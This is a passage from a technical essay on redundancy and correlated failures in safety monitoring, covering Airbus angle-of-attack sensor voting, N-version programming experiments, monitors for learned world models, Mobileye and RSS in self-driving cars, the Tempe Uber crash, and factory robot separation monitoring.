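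A majority vote makes agreement between faulty sensors dangerous. Pen Test Partners' *Airbus AoA angle of attack sensor issue* describes such a vote on the closely related A321, which compares its three sensors and discounts one that appears faulty. If the readings are 4.2, 3.8 and 15 degrees, the vote discards the 15, even when it is the only correct reading. David and Sartorius do not describe the voting on the Perpignan flight, but the outcome is consistent with a majority vote, since the two frozen sensors left the protections inoperative even though the third was working.

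The crew then decided to demonstrate those protections at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus performs this check at about 14,000. They reduced thrust and waited for the protections to act. The cockpit display showed the speeds at which this should happen, but the computers calculated those speeds from the frozen angle, so the displayed limits fell in proportion to the aircraft's speed and the aircraft could never reach them by slowing down. A limit at 80% of the current speed, for instance, would be 160 knots when the aircraft was flying at 200 and 80 knots when it was flying at 100.

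The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, close to the correct angle, so the investigators know the third sensor was working. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose, as pilots learn to do. But the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser to its full nose-up position, and he lost control. The BEA blamed the crash on the improvised, low-altitude test as well as the frozen sensors.

Another check had detected a problem. The aircraft's computers estimate its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burnt. In steady flight, lift equals weight, and at a given angle of attack lift is roughly proportional to the square of the speed. With the measured angle stuck, halving the speed would cut the first estimate to about a quarter, while the fuel-based estimate would barely change. The two estimates did diverge, and a message to check the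 weight appeared, but the crew didn't notice it.

This case clearly shows the difference between duplication and independent evidence. The comparison of two sensors missed the ice, but a comparison with the fuel record, which ice could not affect, revealed it. However, the resulting message could not control the aircraft, so it helped only if somebody read it.

Satcom Guru's *737 AOA and Redundancy* (2019) recounts a later incident in which the same kind of fault activated the protection when it was not needed. Two sensors on an A321 became blocked during its climb. The aircraft descended at about 4,000 feet per minute before the commander pulled the stick fully back and levelled it, according to an interim report by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU. Two sensors that agree on a wrong value can therefore make a protection system either miss a danger or intervene dangerously.

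A US Department of Transportation rule requires A320-family aircraft to have newer flight-control computers whose monitoring better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. Such monitoring could, for example, check how a reading changes over time. A reading that stays at 4.2 degrees while the aircraft loses half its speed in level flight is implausible, whatever the neighbouring sensor reads.

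### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

After an accident like Ariane's, an obvious remedy is to have different people write the software for each channel, an approach called N-version programming. Several teams write programs from the same specification, the programs receive the same inputs, and a voter selects the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

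The method's promised reliability depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption statistically. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them.

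Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests. The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But the failures clustered:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
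| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

At least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs in total. To find what independence predicts, let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the programs' individual failure rates. The probability that none fails on an input is

> *P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

The probability *P*₁ that exactly one program fails is a similar sum, with one program failing and all the others succeeding in each term. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. With the measured failure rates, this is about 127 inputs in a million, a tenth of the number observed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at their chosen confidence level.

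By the same counts, a single program failed on average on about 700 of the million inputs. A randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13, compared with about 0.4 if their failures had been independent. Adding a second program therefore cut the number of undetected failures by a factor of more than 50, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of nearly 2,000.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but unreliable with limited precision. Angles of 0.01 and 0.02 radians differ by a factor of two, but their cosines are 0.99995 and 0.99980. This shared mistake rarely made two programs fail on the same input, but another did so more often. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases.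 As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been about 0.01.

Keeping the programmers apart did not prevent shared faults. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson estimated that about half of the faults they found involved at least two programs. They suggested that some parts of the problem might be harder than others, or that unusual mistakes are easier to catch in testing, so the common ones are more likely to remain.

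### The argument over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming objected, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They complained mainly that the experiment had tested a casual classroom version of the method. They pointed to the short specification, the small programs, the lack of a prescribed development process and the use of only 200 acceptance tests. They also cited their own six-program experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

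In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA group had counted identical faults but, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, had not checked whether programs failed on the same inputs. Two programs can fail on the same input even when their faults are different and in unrelated parts of the code. The longer UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which may have made the six programs more alike even though each was written in a different programming language.

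The best evidence on the main complaint comes from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Kelly was one of the researchers, and the development process was closely related to UCLA's. The researchers also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The more disciplined process did not eliminate coincident failures in this experiment, but nobody had run a controlled comparison to show whether it reduced them.

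Both experiments nevertheless found a large benefit from voting:

| | Knight and Leveson | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of one program | 0.0007 | 0.006 |
| Average failure rate of three programs with a vote | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |

The critics' objection to what counted as failure was stronger. Joseph argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors at the same time. If they fail in different ways, the voter can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no output when someone needs it has also failed. Which of them is right depends on whether the machine can stop safely when the programs disagree. A railway can turn its signals red and many robots can brake, but an aircraft in flight still needs an output.

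Joseph's distinction is less reassuring for safety monitors, because a monitor's verdict is usually yes or no. If two monitors misjudge the same unsafe action, they both approve it and there is no disagreement to detect, even if one missed the obstacle and the other misjudged the braking distance.

The experiment was limited to programs of 327 to 1,004 lines written by students. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other applications, and that the method could still work if designers allowed for dependent failures. Their narrower conclusion, that developing programs separately does not justify multiplying their failure rates, has a simple mathematical explanation.

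### Why hard inputs defeat several versions

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explained how programs can fail together even if their developers work in complete isolation. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a given specification. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. If we pick a program at random and give it a random input, it fails with probability

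> *μ* = E[*θ*]

where E means the average over all inputs. Now pick two programs independently. On a particular input *x*, both fail with probability *θ*(*x*) × *θ*(*x*), since neither team influenced the other. Over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is therefore E[*θ*²]. The variance of the difficulty is

> Var(*θ*) = E[(*θ* − *μ*)²] = E[*θ*²] − 2*μ*E[*θ*] + *μ*² = E[*θ*²] − *μ*²

because E[*θ*] is *μ*. Rearranging gives the result:

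> probability that both fail = *μ*² + Var(*θ*)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that 10% of programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on the other 99%. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Two randomly chosen programs both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If their failures were independent, that probability would be one in a million. When one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other program's chance of failing is 10% instead of 0.1%.

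This gives almost the same number as the beta-factor model with *β* at 10%, but in this example no shared fault broke both programs and neither team copied the other. With a third program, the probability that all fail together is 0.01 × 0.1³, or one in 100,000. That is ten times lower than with two programs, rather than a thousand times lower.

Knight and Leveson's figures are consistent with this. Their joint failure rate of about 13 in a million and average failure rate of 0.07% imply that input difficulty had a standard deviation of roughly 0.35%, five times the average. Most inputs caused no failures, but a few caused several programs to fail.

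For the most critical systems, it is impractical for a manufacturer to prove by testing that its own versions are an exception. Knight and Leveson explain that American aviation rules in effect allow a critical system to fail at most once in a billion hours. A single test system would need about 114,000 years to run that long. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

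### Methods with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both programs come from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for both. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller considered two pools of programs, A and B, that come from deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and both programs fail with probability

> E[*θ*ᴬ*θ*ᴮ] = *μ*ᴬ*μ*ᴮ + Cov(*θ*ᴬ, *θ*ᴮ)

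Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other too. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The pair then fails together less often than if their failures were independent.

For example, laser light can pass through clean glass, but an ultrasonic sensor can detect the glass because it reflects sound well. A thick curtain absorbs much of the sound from an ultrasonic sensor, but a laser detects it easily. Suppose 1% of situations involve glass and defeat 10% of laser monitors, and a different 1% involve curtains and defeat 10% of ultrasonic monitors. Each type fails on average once in 1,000 situations, but a laser monitor and an ultrasonic monitor never fail together, because no situation is hard for both.

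Even a small overlap in the situations that are hard for both monitors can raise the joint failure rate above what independence predicts. If one in fifty of the glass situations were equally hard for the ultrasonic monitor, the joint failure rate would be 0.0002 × 0.1 × 0.1, or two in a million, which is twice the rate under independence. That is still one-fiftieth of the rate for two laser monitors from the same pool, so falling short of independence is not by itself a reason to reject a second method.

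Two methods can also be less different than they seem. The laser and the ultrasonic sensor might both sit at ankle height and miss a table top. The six UCLA programs were written in six languages, but this gives little protection against a fault in the algorithm they all had to follow. Hardware designers look for specific ways several components could fail together and change the design to prevent those failures. Knight and Leveson recommended this approach instead of hoping that separate teams will make different mistakes.

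### A second encoder trained on the same data

Writing extra versions used to be expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that large language models have made it cheap enough for people to start experimenting with many versions again. If one model writes them all, however, they come from the same pool in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, and perhaps a narrower one than 27 students would provide. Adding more versions doesn't make the hard inputs any easier.

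The same reasoning applies to a world model's encoder, with training runs in place of programming teams. The difficulty of a situation is the share of training runs that would produce an encoder that gets it wrong. Starting from different random weights makes the runs differ, but if they use the same recordings, training goal and camera, nearly all the encoders may well get the same situations wrong.

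A monitor's own error rate can't show how often it fails together with another monitor. Suppose two encoders each cause a monitor to approve 2% of unsafe actions. If every unsafe action is equally difficult, both monitors approve the same one in 0.04% of cases. If 2% of the unsafe actions fool every encoder and the rest fool none, both monitors approve the same 2%, and the second encoder adds computing time without catching any more unsafe actions.

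Two experiments from 2026 give some evidence of which case learned models are closer to. On Cao and Bansal's slippery track, the members of an ensemble agreed closely on wrong forecasts. This is almost the extreme case, with a difficulty close to one, but the members shared an encoder, so two complete world models might have differed more.

In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards that involved the movable block, and the filter with the jointly trained encoder accepted 11.6%. Requiring both filters to approve each action would let through 1.8% of these hazards if the filters failed independently, but the individual rates allow anything from 0 to 11.6%. The true figure is probably well above 1.8%, because both latents mostly omitted the block. The filter with the separate safety encoder accepted only 2.9% alone, so pairing it with the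 filter on the planner's latent would let through at most 2.9%.

Requiring two approvals can also make the robot refuse more safe actions. The first two filters refused 30.2% and 31.8% of safe actions, so together they would refuse at least 31.8%, and up to 62% if they refused different ones. For the planner's latent and the separate encoder, the range is 30.2% to 46.3%. The more the two monitors' errors differ, the more protection the second one adds and the more often the robot stops.

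A developer can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same labelled actions and counting how often both approve an unsafe one. The maze log contained about 16,000 hazards. If two monitors each miss 2% of them independently, both should miss the same hazard about six times. Sixty joint misses would mean that the pair lets through about ten times as many hazards as independence predicts. If the overlap comes from something the shared camera can't record, such as an obstacle in thick fog, the second monitor needs a different kind of sensor, as in some self-driving cars.

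## The distance rule and the second channel in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars often carry several kinds of sensor, but a second sensor helps only if part of the system uses its evidence separately. The gap to the car in front is a good test case because it is one of the few road hazards for which engineers have an exact rule.

The rule comes from Mobileye, a Jerusalem company that supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. RSS turns five common-sense principles into formulas. The simplest formula covers rear-end collisions, and the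 others cover reckless cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and the duty to avoid an accident when it is safe to do so.

### The following distance

RSS counts the gap between two cars in a single lane as safe if they wouldn't touch even when the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The rule allows for the follower taking a moment to respond, during which it might accelerate, and then braking, perhaps more gently than the car in front.

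Write *v* for the follower's speed and *w* for the front car's speed. The response time is *ρ*, and *a* is the most the follower might accelerate during it. The follower then brakes by at least *b*, while the front car brakes by at most *B*. The smallest safe gap is

> *d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is how far the front car travels before it stops.

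If both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the follower and at most 8 m/s² by the front car, then

> *d* = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43.2 metres

This is enough because the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it positive when they have stopped. The front car brakes harder, so once the two cars have the same speed, the gap keeps shrinking until both stop. A follower with a safe gap can't hit the front car unless the gap first becomes unsafe. When it does, RSS requires the follower to brake after the response time, and the definition of a safe gap guarantees it enough room. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this argument and a similar one for two cars driving towards each other. In that case each car needs room for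 its whole stopping distance, and with the same numbers the two distances add up to about 136 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle on reasonable values for the rule's parameters. If *B* were infinite, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still and leave 68 metres, which they reject because traffic could not flow normally. But if a front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule assumes 8, the follower needs 48 metres instead of 43. The follower's own braking depends on its tyres and the road, and on a wet surface where it can manage only 3 m/s², it needs 62 metres. The rule has no learned parts, but it can be wrong about braking in the same way as the world model that learned on a dry floor.

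### A correct rule and a wrong distance

Suppose the true gap is 30 metres but the car's perception software reports 45. The rule requires 43.2, so the gap passes. If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres, leaving the follower 55 metres to stop. If the follower does only what RSS requires, it needs 68 metres, so it hits the stationary car at about 10 metres per second, or 37 km/h. Braking at 5.2 m/s² would have prevented the collision, but the rule assumes only 4.

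The rule gives a false-safe verdict here even though its proof is correct. Errors in perceived speed have a similar effect. If the front car is driving at 15 metres per second and perception reports 20, the rule requires 43 metres when the follower needs 54. If perception misses the front car altogether, the rule has no gap to check.

RSS therefore counts as a grounded physical constraint only if the distance is measured. Radar measures distance by timing an echo. A neural network has to infer distance from a camera image, and the policy may well use the same inference.

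### Rushby's case for guarding the model

Checking a proposed action is often the easier part of the problem. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested such a check in simulation by adding a fallback layer to a machine-learned planner. The layer replaced the planner's trajectory if, for example, it left the drivable surface, came too close to another road user or required impossible steering. Collisions fell by 95% and close calls by 40%, while overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. But the layer compared trajectories with the predicted movements of other road users, so it still depended on those predictions.

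In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) build their proposal around this dependence. Citing RSS as an example, they argue that conventional software can check whether an action is safe, but only if it has a good model of the car's surroundings. In *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy*, Rushby (2021) calls such a checker "utterly dependent on model(s)". This raises the question of where the monitor's model should come from.

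A monitor could build a crude model from its own radar, as the emergency braking in many ordinary cars does. Jha and colleagues support this for last-second protection and for checking that the car is still on the type of road it was designed for. But such a monitor has no access to the car's plan, so if the car swings wide to give a cyclist room, a lane-keeping monitor might steer it back towards the cyclist.

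To judge a plan several seconds ahead, the monitor needs a model closer to the main system's. They argue that if conventional software could build a model that good, the main system could use it too, and if it couldn't, the monitor would raise false alarms. A monitor with its own neural networks would be as hard to verify as the system it checks. It would also be less trustworthy, because the company would probably spend less on developing and testing it.

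They conclude that the monitor should use the main system's model, or one built from mostly the same sensors and software, and that engineers should focus on making that model accurate. Liu and colleagues advise nearly the opposite, that redundancy should be independent of the safety world model.

The model can be imperfect, but Jha and colleagues require it to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that looks safe in the model is safe in the world. It may make some safe actions look dangerous. It also has to represent the things people write safety rules about, such as pedestrians and vehicles, so a latent representation whose numbers have no agreed meaning would not qualify.

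They propose keeping the model accurate with a loop called predictive processing. The model predicts what each sensor should report next, and the software compares the prediction with the actual report. Small errors lead to small corrections, but a large error counts as a surprise, and a second layer of software then decides whether to distrust the sensor, revise the model or change what the car is doing.

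For example, suppose a car on a motorway approaches a van with a bicycle painted on its back. At close range, the camera's object detector starts to report a bicycle. The model had predicted a van, so the prediction error is large, and the second layer can apply the rule that bicycles are not allowed on that motorway. This layer can also add possible objects to the model, such as a car that might be hidden behind a truck. These additions only make the model more cautious, so mistaken ones shouldn't make it less safe.

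The method has the same weakness as Cao and Bansal's prediction error and the power grid's residual. In Jha and colleagues' example, a perception system cannot detect red cars, so it neither predicts nor reports any, and the prediction error stays small until the collision.

The 15-metre error can pass in the same way. If the true gap is 30 metres and shrinking by 2 metres per second, perception reports 45 metres now and 43 a second later. The model predicted 43, so nothing looks wrong. Jha and colleagues want developers to find such persistent faults before the car is on the road, by driving it a few million miles in simulation and comparing the model it builds with the simulated world. That should work for red cars, but it can't reveal a hazard that the simulator also leaves out. They describe their paper as purely conceptual, and in 2021 Rushby still said the architecture needed experimental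 validation.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and Jha and colleagues reproduce its timeline of how the car's software classified her:

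| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle |

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, roughly the Uber car's speed, covers 112 metres in 5.6 seconds. With a half-second response and braking of 4 m/s², it can stop in 60 metres. The sensors therefore detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop.

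The car detected the pedestrian but failed to predict her path correctly. Its three kinds of sensor all fed a single object tracker, and whenever the classification of an object changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The tracker therefore never established that she was moving across the road. An RSS check that relied on this tracker would also have missed that she was crossing.

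Jha and colleagues see the crash as an argument for predictive processing. Bicycles usually move along with traffic and pedestrians usually cross it, so a tracker that kept its history could have compared the bicycle and pedestrian hypotheses and favoured the one that better predicted her next position.

The car, a Volvo, came from the factory with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its automated system was driving. According to the NTSB, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system switched on, varying how the pedestrian moved. The NTSB reported that the car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour before hitting her in the other three.

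These simulations suggest that a simple monitor with its own sensors and software could have caught an error that the car's main system missed. But they are a manufacturer's simulations of its own product, so they don't prove that she would have survived. Jha and colleagues support this type of last-second monitor. However, keeping the monitor would have required someone to solve the radar interference and decide which braking command should take priority.

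Uber's own system could also brake, but Uber worried about false alarms. So when the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed hard braking for a second while it verified the hazard.

### Two subsystems that each see everything

One of Mobileye's channels uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar. As Mobileye's *True Redundancy* explains, many cars use different sensors for different parts of the scene and combine the results into one world model. By contrast, each of Mobileye's channels has to detect everything and build its own complete model of the scene.

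This makes the steady 15-metre error detectable. If the cameras put the front car 45 metres away and the radar measures 30, the two disagree, however consistent each has been over time. A red car's colour also wouldn't affect the radar. Within each subsystem, Mobileye uses more than one algorithm for critical functions. For example, one can detect a vehicle by recognising its appearance in a single camera image, and another by triangulating its position from several cameras. A strangely shaped truck might cause only the first method to fail, but both could fail in thick fog.

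Mobileye's approach also weakens one of Jha and colleagues' objections to a second system, at least for the cameras. Mobileye uses its camera-only technology in driver-assistance products for ordinary cars, so the camera subsystem gets a great deal of development and road testing. The objection may still apply to the radar and lidar subsystem.

Prediction error can sometimes catch what a second channel misses. In an example from Jha and colleagues, an overturned truck hides the vehicles behind it, and their disappearance causes large prediction errors even if no network recognises the truck. Two perception channels that had both learned only from upright trucks might agree that the road was clear. The two approaches can be combined. Rushby's 2021 version optionally adds a deliberately different second model on a separate computer, which would periodically exchange its contents with the first.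 Like Mobileye, he assumes that different classes of sensor fail independently, as when the sun dazzles a camera but doesn't affect the radar.

### How much rests on independence

Mobileye writes that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of each subsystem's probability of missing it. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same calculation with times between failures. Its goal is at most one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. If each of two independent sensing systems fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, a tenth of the rate the goal allows.

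In the beta-factor model, if 1% of each system's failures had a common cause, the two systems would fail together about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the goal allows. To meet the goal, that share must be below 0.1%.

The independence assumption also makes testing practical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one fatality in a billion hours of driving. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would require driving those miles again. They say their approach needs only about 100,000 hours of recorded data, because engineers can validate each sensing subsystem separately against a much less demanding target.

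But testing the subsystems separately doesn't measure how often they fail together. If 1% of failures had a common cause, even 100,000 hours of testing both together would produce only 0.1 joint failures on average. Engineers would probably see none, so they couldn't distinguish this 1% share from complete independence. Much of the reduction in testing comes from not collecting the data needed to check that the subsystems fail independently.

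Mobileye's subsystems could still share several things. Mobileye lists one map service, REM, which it builds from data that many vehicles collect, and one family of processors, EyeQ. The subsystems could also share localization, the process of working out where the car is on the map. If both relied on the same map and position, a one-metre error could shift the lane for both. They also feed the same driving policy and RSS rule, so a braking value that is wrong for a wet road is wrong whichever sensors the car uses.

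Training can also link the two subsystems. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe a large "teacher" network that runs offline and trains smaller networks for different Mobileye products. If one teacher trained the networks in both subsystems, they could repeat its errors even if they shared no sensors. Researchers have also shown that a specially made object can fool a camera and a lidar at the same time.

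### The price of braking for nothing

With a second channel, the car also needs a rule for what to do when the channels disagree. If either channel can trigger braking, the car will brake whenever either one wrongly detects an obstacle. Unnecessary braking is uncomfortable, and it can be dangerous when another car is close behind. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats avoiding it as a separate safety requirement, alongside detecting real obstacles.

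Suppose each channel misses one real obstacle in 1,000 and brakes for nothing on one clear occasion in 1,000. If all these errors are independent, the rule for combining the channels gives roughly these rates:

| The car brakes if | Obstacles missed | Braking for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Its only channel asks | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two channels asks | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 |
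| Both of two channels ask | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Any of three channels asks | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| At least two of three ask | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

With two channels, designers can greatly reduce one type of error only by doubling the other. With a third channel, they can reduce both by using a majority vote. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (2025) reports a threefold increase in unnecessary braking when any of three sensors can trigger the brakes.

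BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a system that drives by itself in limited conditions, uses a vote like this. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, its normal driving channel combines all the sensors, while the system separately calculates a safety constraint from each sensor channel. If the car violates two or more of these constraints, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory. Suppose the combined channel and the camera put the vehicle ahead at 45 metres, but radar and lidar measure 30. The car would violate the radar and lidar constraints, so the fallback would take over even though the normal channel detected no problem.

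The vote can also be wrong. If heavy fog hides an obstacle from the camera and the lidar, they outvote the radar's correct warning two to one. A majority vote may have rejected the working sensor on the A320 near Perpignan in a similar way.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

Voting works for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to brake, but not for the shape of a lane, because three systems can give three different answers. Mobileye therefore uses an arrangement it calls primary, guardian and fallback. The primary system proposes a path, and the fallback system independently proposes another. The guardian only checks whether the primary's path is valid. If it is, the car follows that path, and otherwise the car follows the fallback's.

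The car can go wrong in this design only if at least two systems fail. If it follows a bad path from the primary, the guardian must have wrongly accepted it. If it follows a bad path from the fallback, then either the primary's path was bad as well or the guardian wrongly rejected a good one. When each system fails with probability *ε*, independently of the others, the probability of a bad result is

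> 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³

which is the same as for a majority vote of three. At one failure in 1,000, it comes to about three in a million. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state the general result, that the error is proportional to *ε*², and they also state the condition that the failures are independent.

A shared error between any two of the systems undermines this. If the guardian shares the error in a tenth of the primary's failures, the car follows a bad path about once in 10,000 cases, and the fallback can't help because the guardian never hands control to it. If the primary and the fallback share the error, the guardian may correctly reject the primary's path but hand control to a system that makes the same mistake, because the basic design doesn't check the fallback's path.

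In Mobileye's braking example, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as a majority vote, because the lidar matters only when the other two disagree, and it must then agree with one of them. But Mobileye's two-subsystem design puts radar and lidar in the same subsystem. If they also shared software, a single fault in it could determine two of the three votes.

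*The Safety Shell* (2023) tests another way to choose between channels. Its three-channel version was safer than all the two-channel systems it was compared with, and better than every other design at letting the car continue its journey. The researchers believe that with several normal planners, one is more likely to find a way around a hazard, so the car is less likely to get stuck on its fallback. The design still needs a capable fallback. If all the options, including the fallback, are about to become dangerous, the software does not look for the least dangerous one.

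A lane, a braking command and a complete plan therefore each need their own rule for settling disagreements. In each case, all the channels share the software that applies the rule. Nobody had built such software for the two braking systems in the Tempe car, and Uber prevented disagreements between them by switching one off.

### A conventional stack beside a learned one

NVIDIA, which supplies a self-driving platform to car makers, divides the work by method, running a conventional driving stack (the chain of software from perception to driving commands) beside a learned one. The conventional stack has explicit steps and rules that engineers can inspect, while the learned stack can handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule. The two methods should be more likely to fail in different situations, which is when Littlewood and Miller's formula predicts the most benefit.

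This separation protects mainly against bad decisions by the learned stack, and much less against bad input data. If both stacks use the same cameras and radar, a dirty lens affects both. A fault in a shared map, position estimate or computer also affects both. A conventional stack may also use neural networks to detect objects, so it could miss the same objects as the learned stack.

How the car chooses between the two stacks matters as much as how they differ. If it switched to the conventional stack only when the learned one reported low confidence, a confidently wrong plan would go undetected, as it did with the ensemble on Cao and Bansal's slippery track. A guardian that separately checked the learned stack's plan against measured distances would not have that weakness. For an RSS check, it would need a distance that did not come from the stack it was checking.

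### What was on the road in 2026

Few of these designs have operated for long without a human operator. *Uber announced the launch of driverless robotaxis in 2027*, a UA.News summary of a Bloomberg report, names only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as carrying passengers in the United States with no operator in the car.

An early version of Mobileye's self-driving system, with separate camera and radar-lidar sensing, ran in six cars near Oslo and six near Frankfurt. Mobileye says the Oslo cars had a safety operator on board. In Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* (2025), the company said it expected to remove the safety driver from a Volkswagen van that uses its system in the United States during 2026. European approval was likely to take most of that year. In June 2026, Mobileye announced its own robotaxi service, with about 100 cars in one American city from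 2027 and roughly 17,000 within five years, according to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026).

Fleet size determines how soon anyone can check the claim of independence on the road. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* allows one dangerous sensing failure per 10 million hours. If each car drives ten hours a day, 100 robotaxis would need about 27 years to cover that many hours, and 17,000 would need about two months.

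## Factory robots that stop on a measured distance

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is easier to supervise than a car. It works in one place, its brakes don't depend on the weather, and standing still is usually safe. Its safety monitor can therefore work without a forecast or the planner's model of the scene. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest person and slows or stops the arm if that distance is too short. Robot standards call this speed and separation monitoring.

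### From the scanner to the motors

In a robot cell, the area set aside for one robot and its task, an arm might assemble gearboxes while workers sometimes bring parts. A planner chooses the arm's movements from camera images, possibly with a learned world model. Near the floor, a laser scanner sweeps a beam across the cell many times a second and times the reflections. The scanner is safety-rated, meaning its maker designed and tested it to a standard that limits how often it may fail dangerously. It keeps its output signal on only while the zone it monitors is clear and its self-tests pass, so a cut cable has the same effect as a person in the zone.

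The signal goes to a safety controller, a small computer that runs only safety logic. Typically, two processors run the same logic and either can stop the robot. As with Ariane 5's two inertial units, this duplication protects against a faulty chip but not against a mistake in the shared program, such as a zone that an engineer drew too small.

In a common type of stop, the arm's own drives brake it first. After a fixed delay, the safety controller cuts power to the motors whether or not the arm has slowed down. Springs then clamp the brakes, which need power to stay open. The planner may keep sending commands, but the motors can no longer carry them out.

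| Step | Separate from the planner | What the monitor may still need from the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the distance | The scanner and its software | Nothing, if the zone is fixed |
| Deciding to stop | The safety controller and its program | The arm's position and speed, if the zone changes with them |
| Stopping | The power switches and spring brakes | The drives, if they brake the arm before the power goes |

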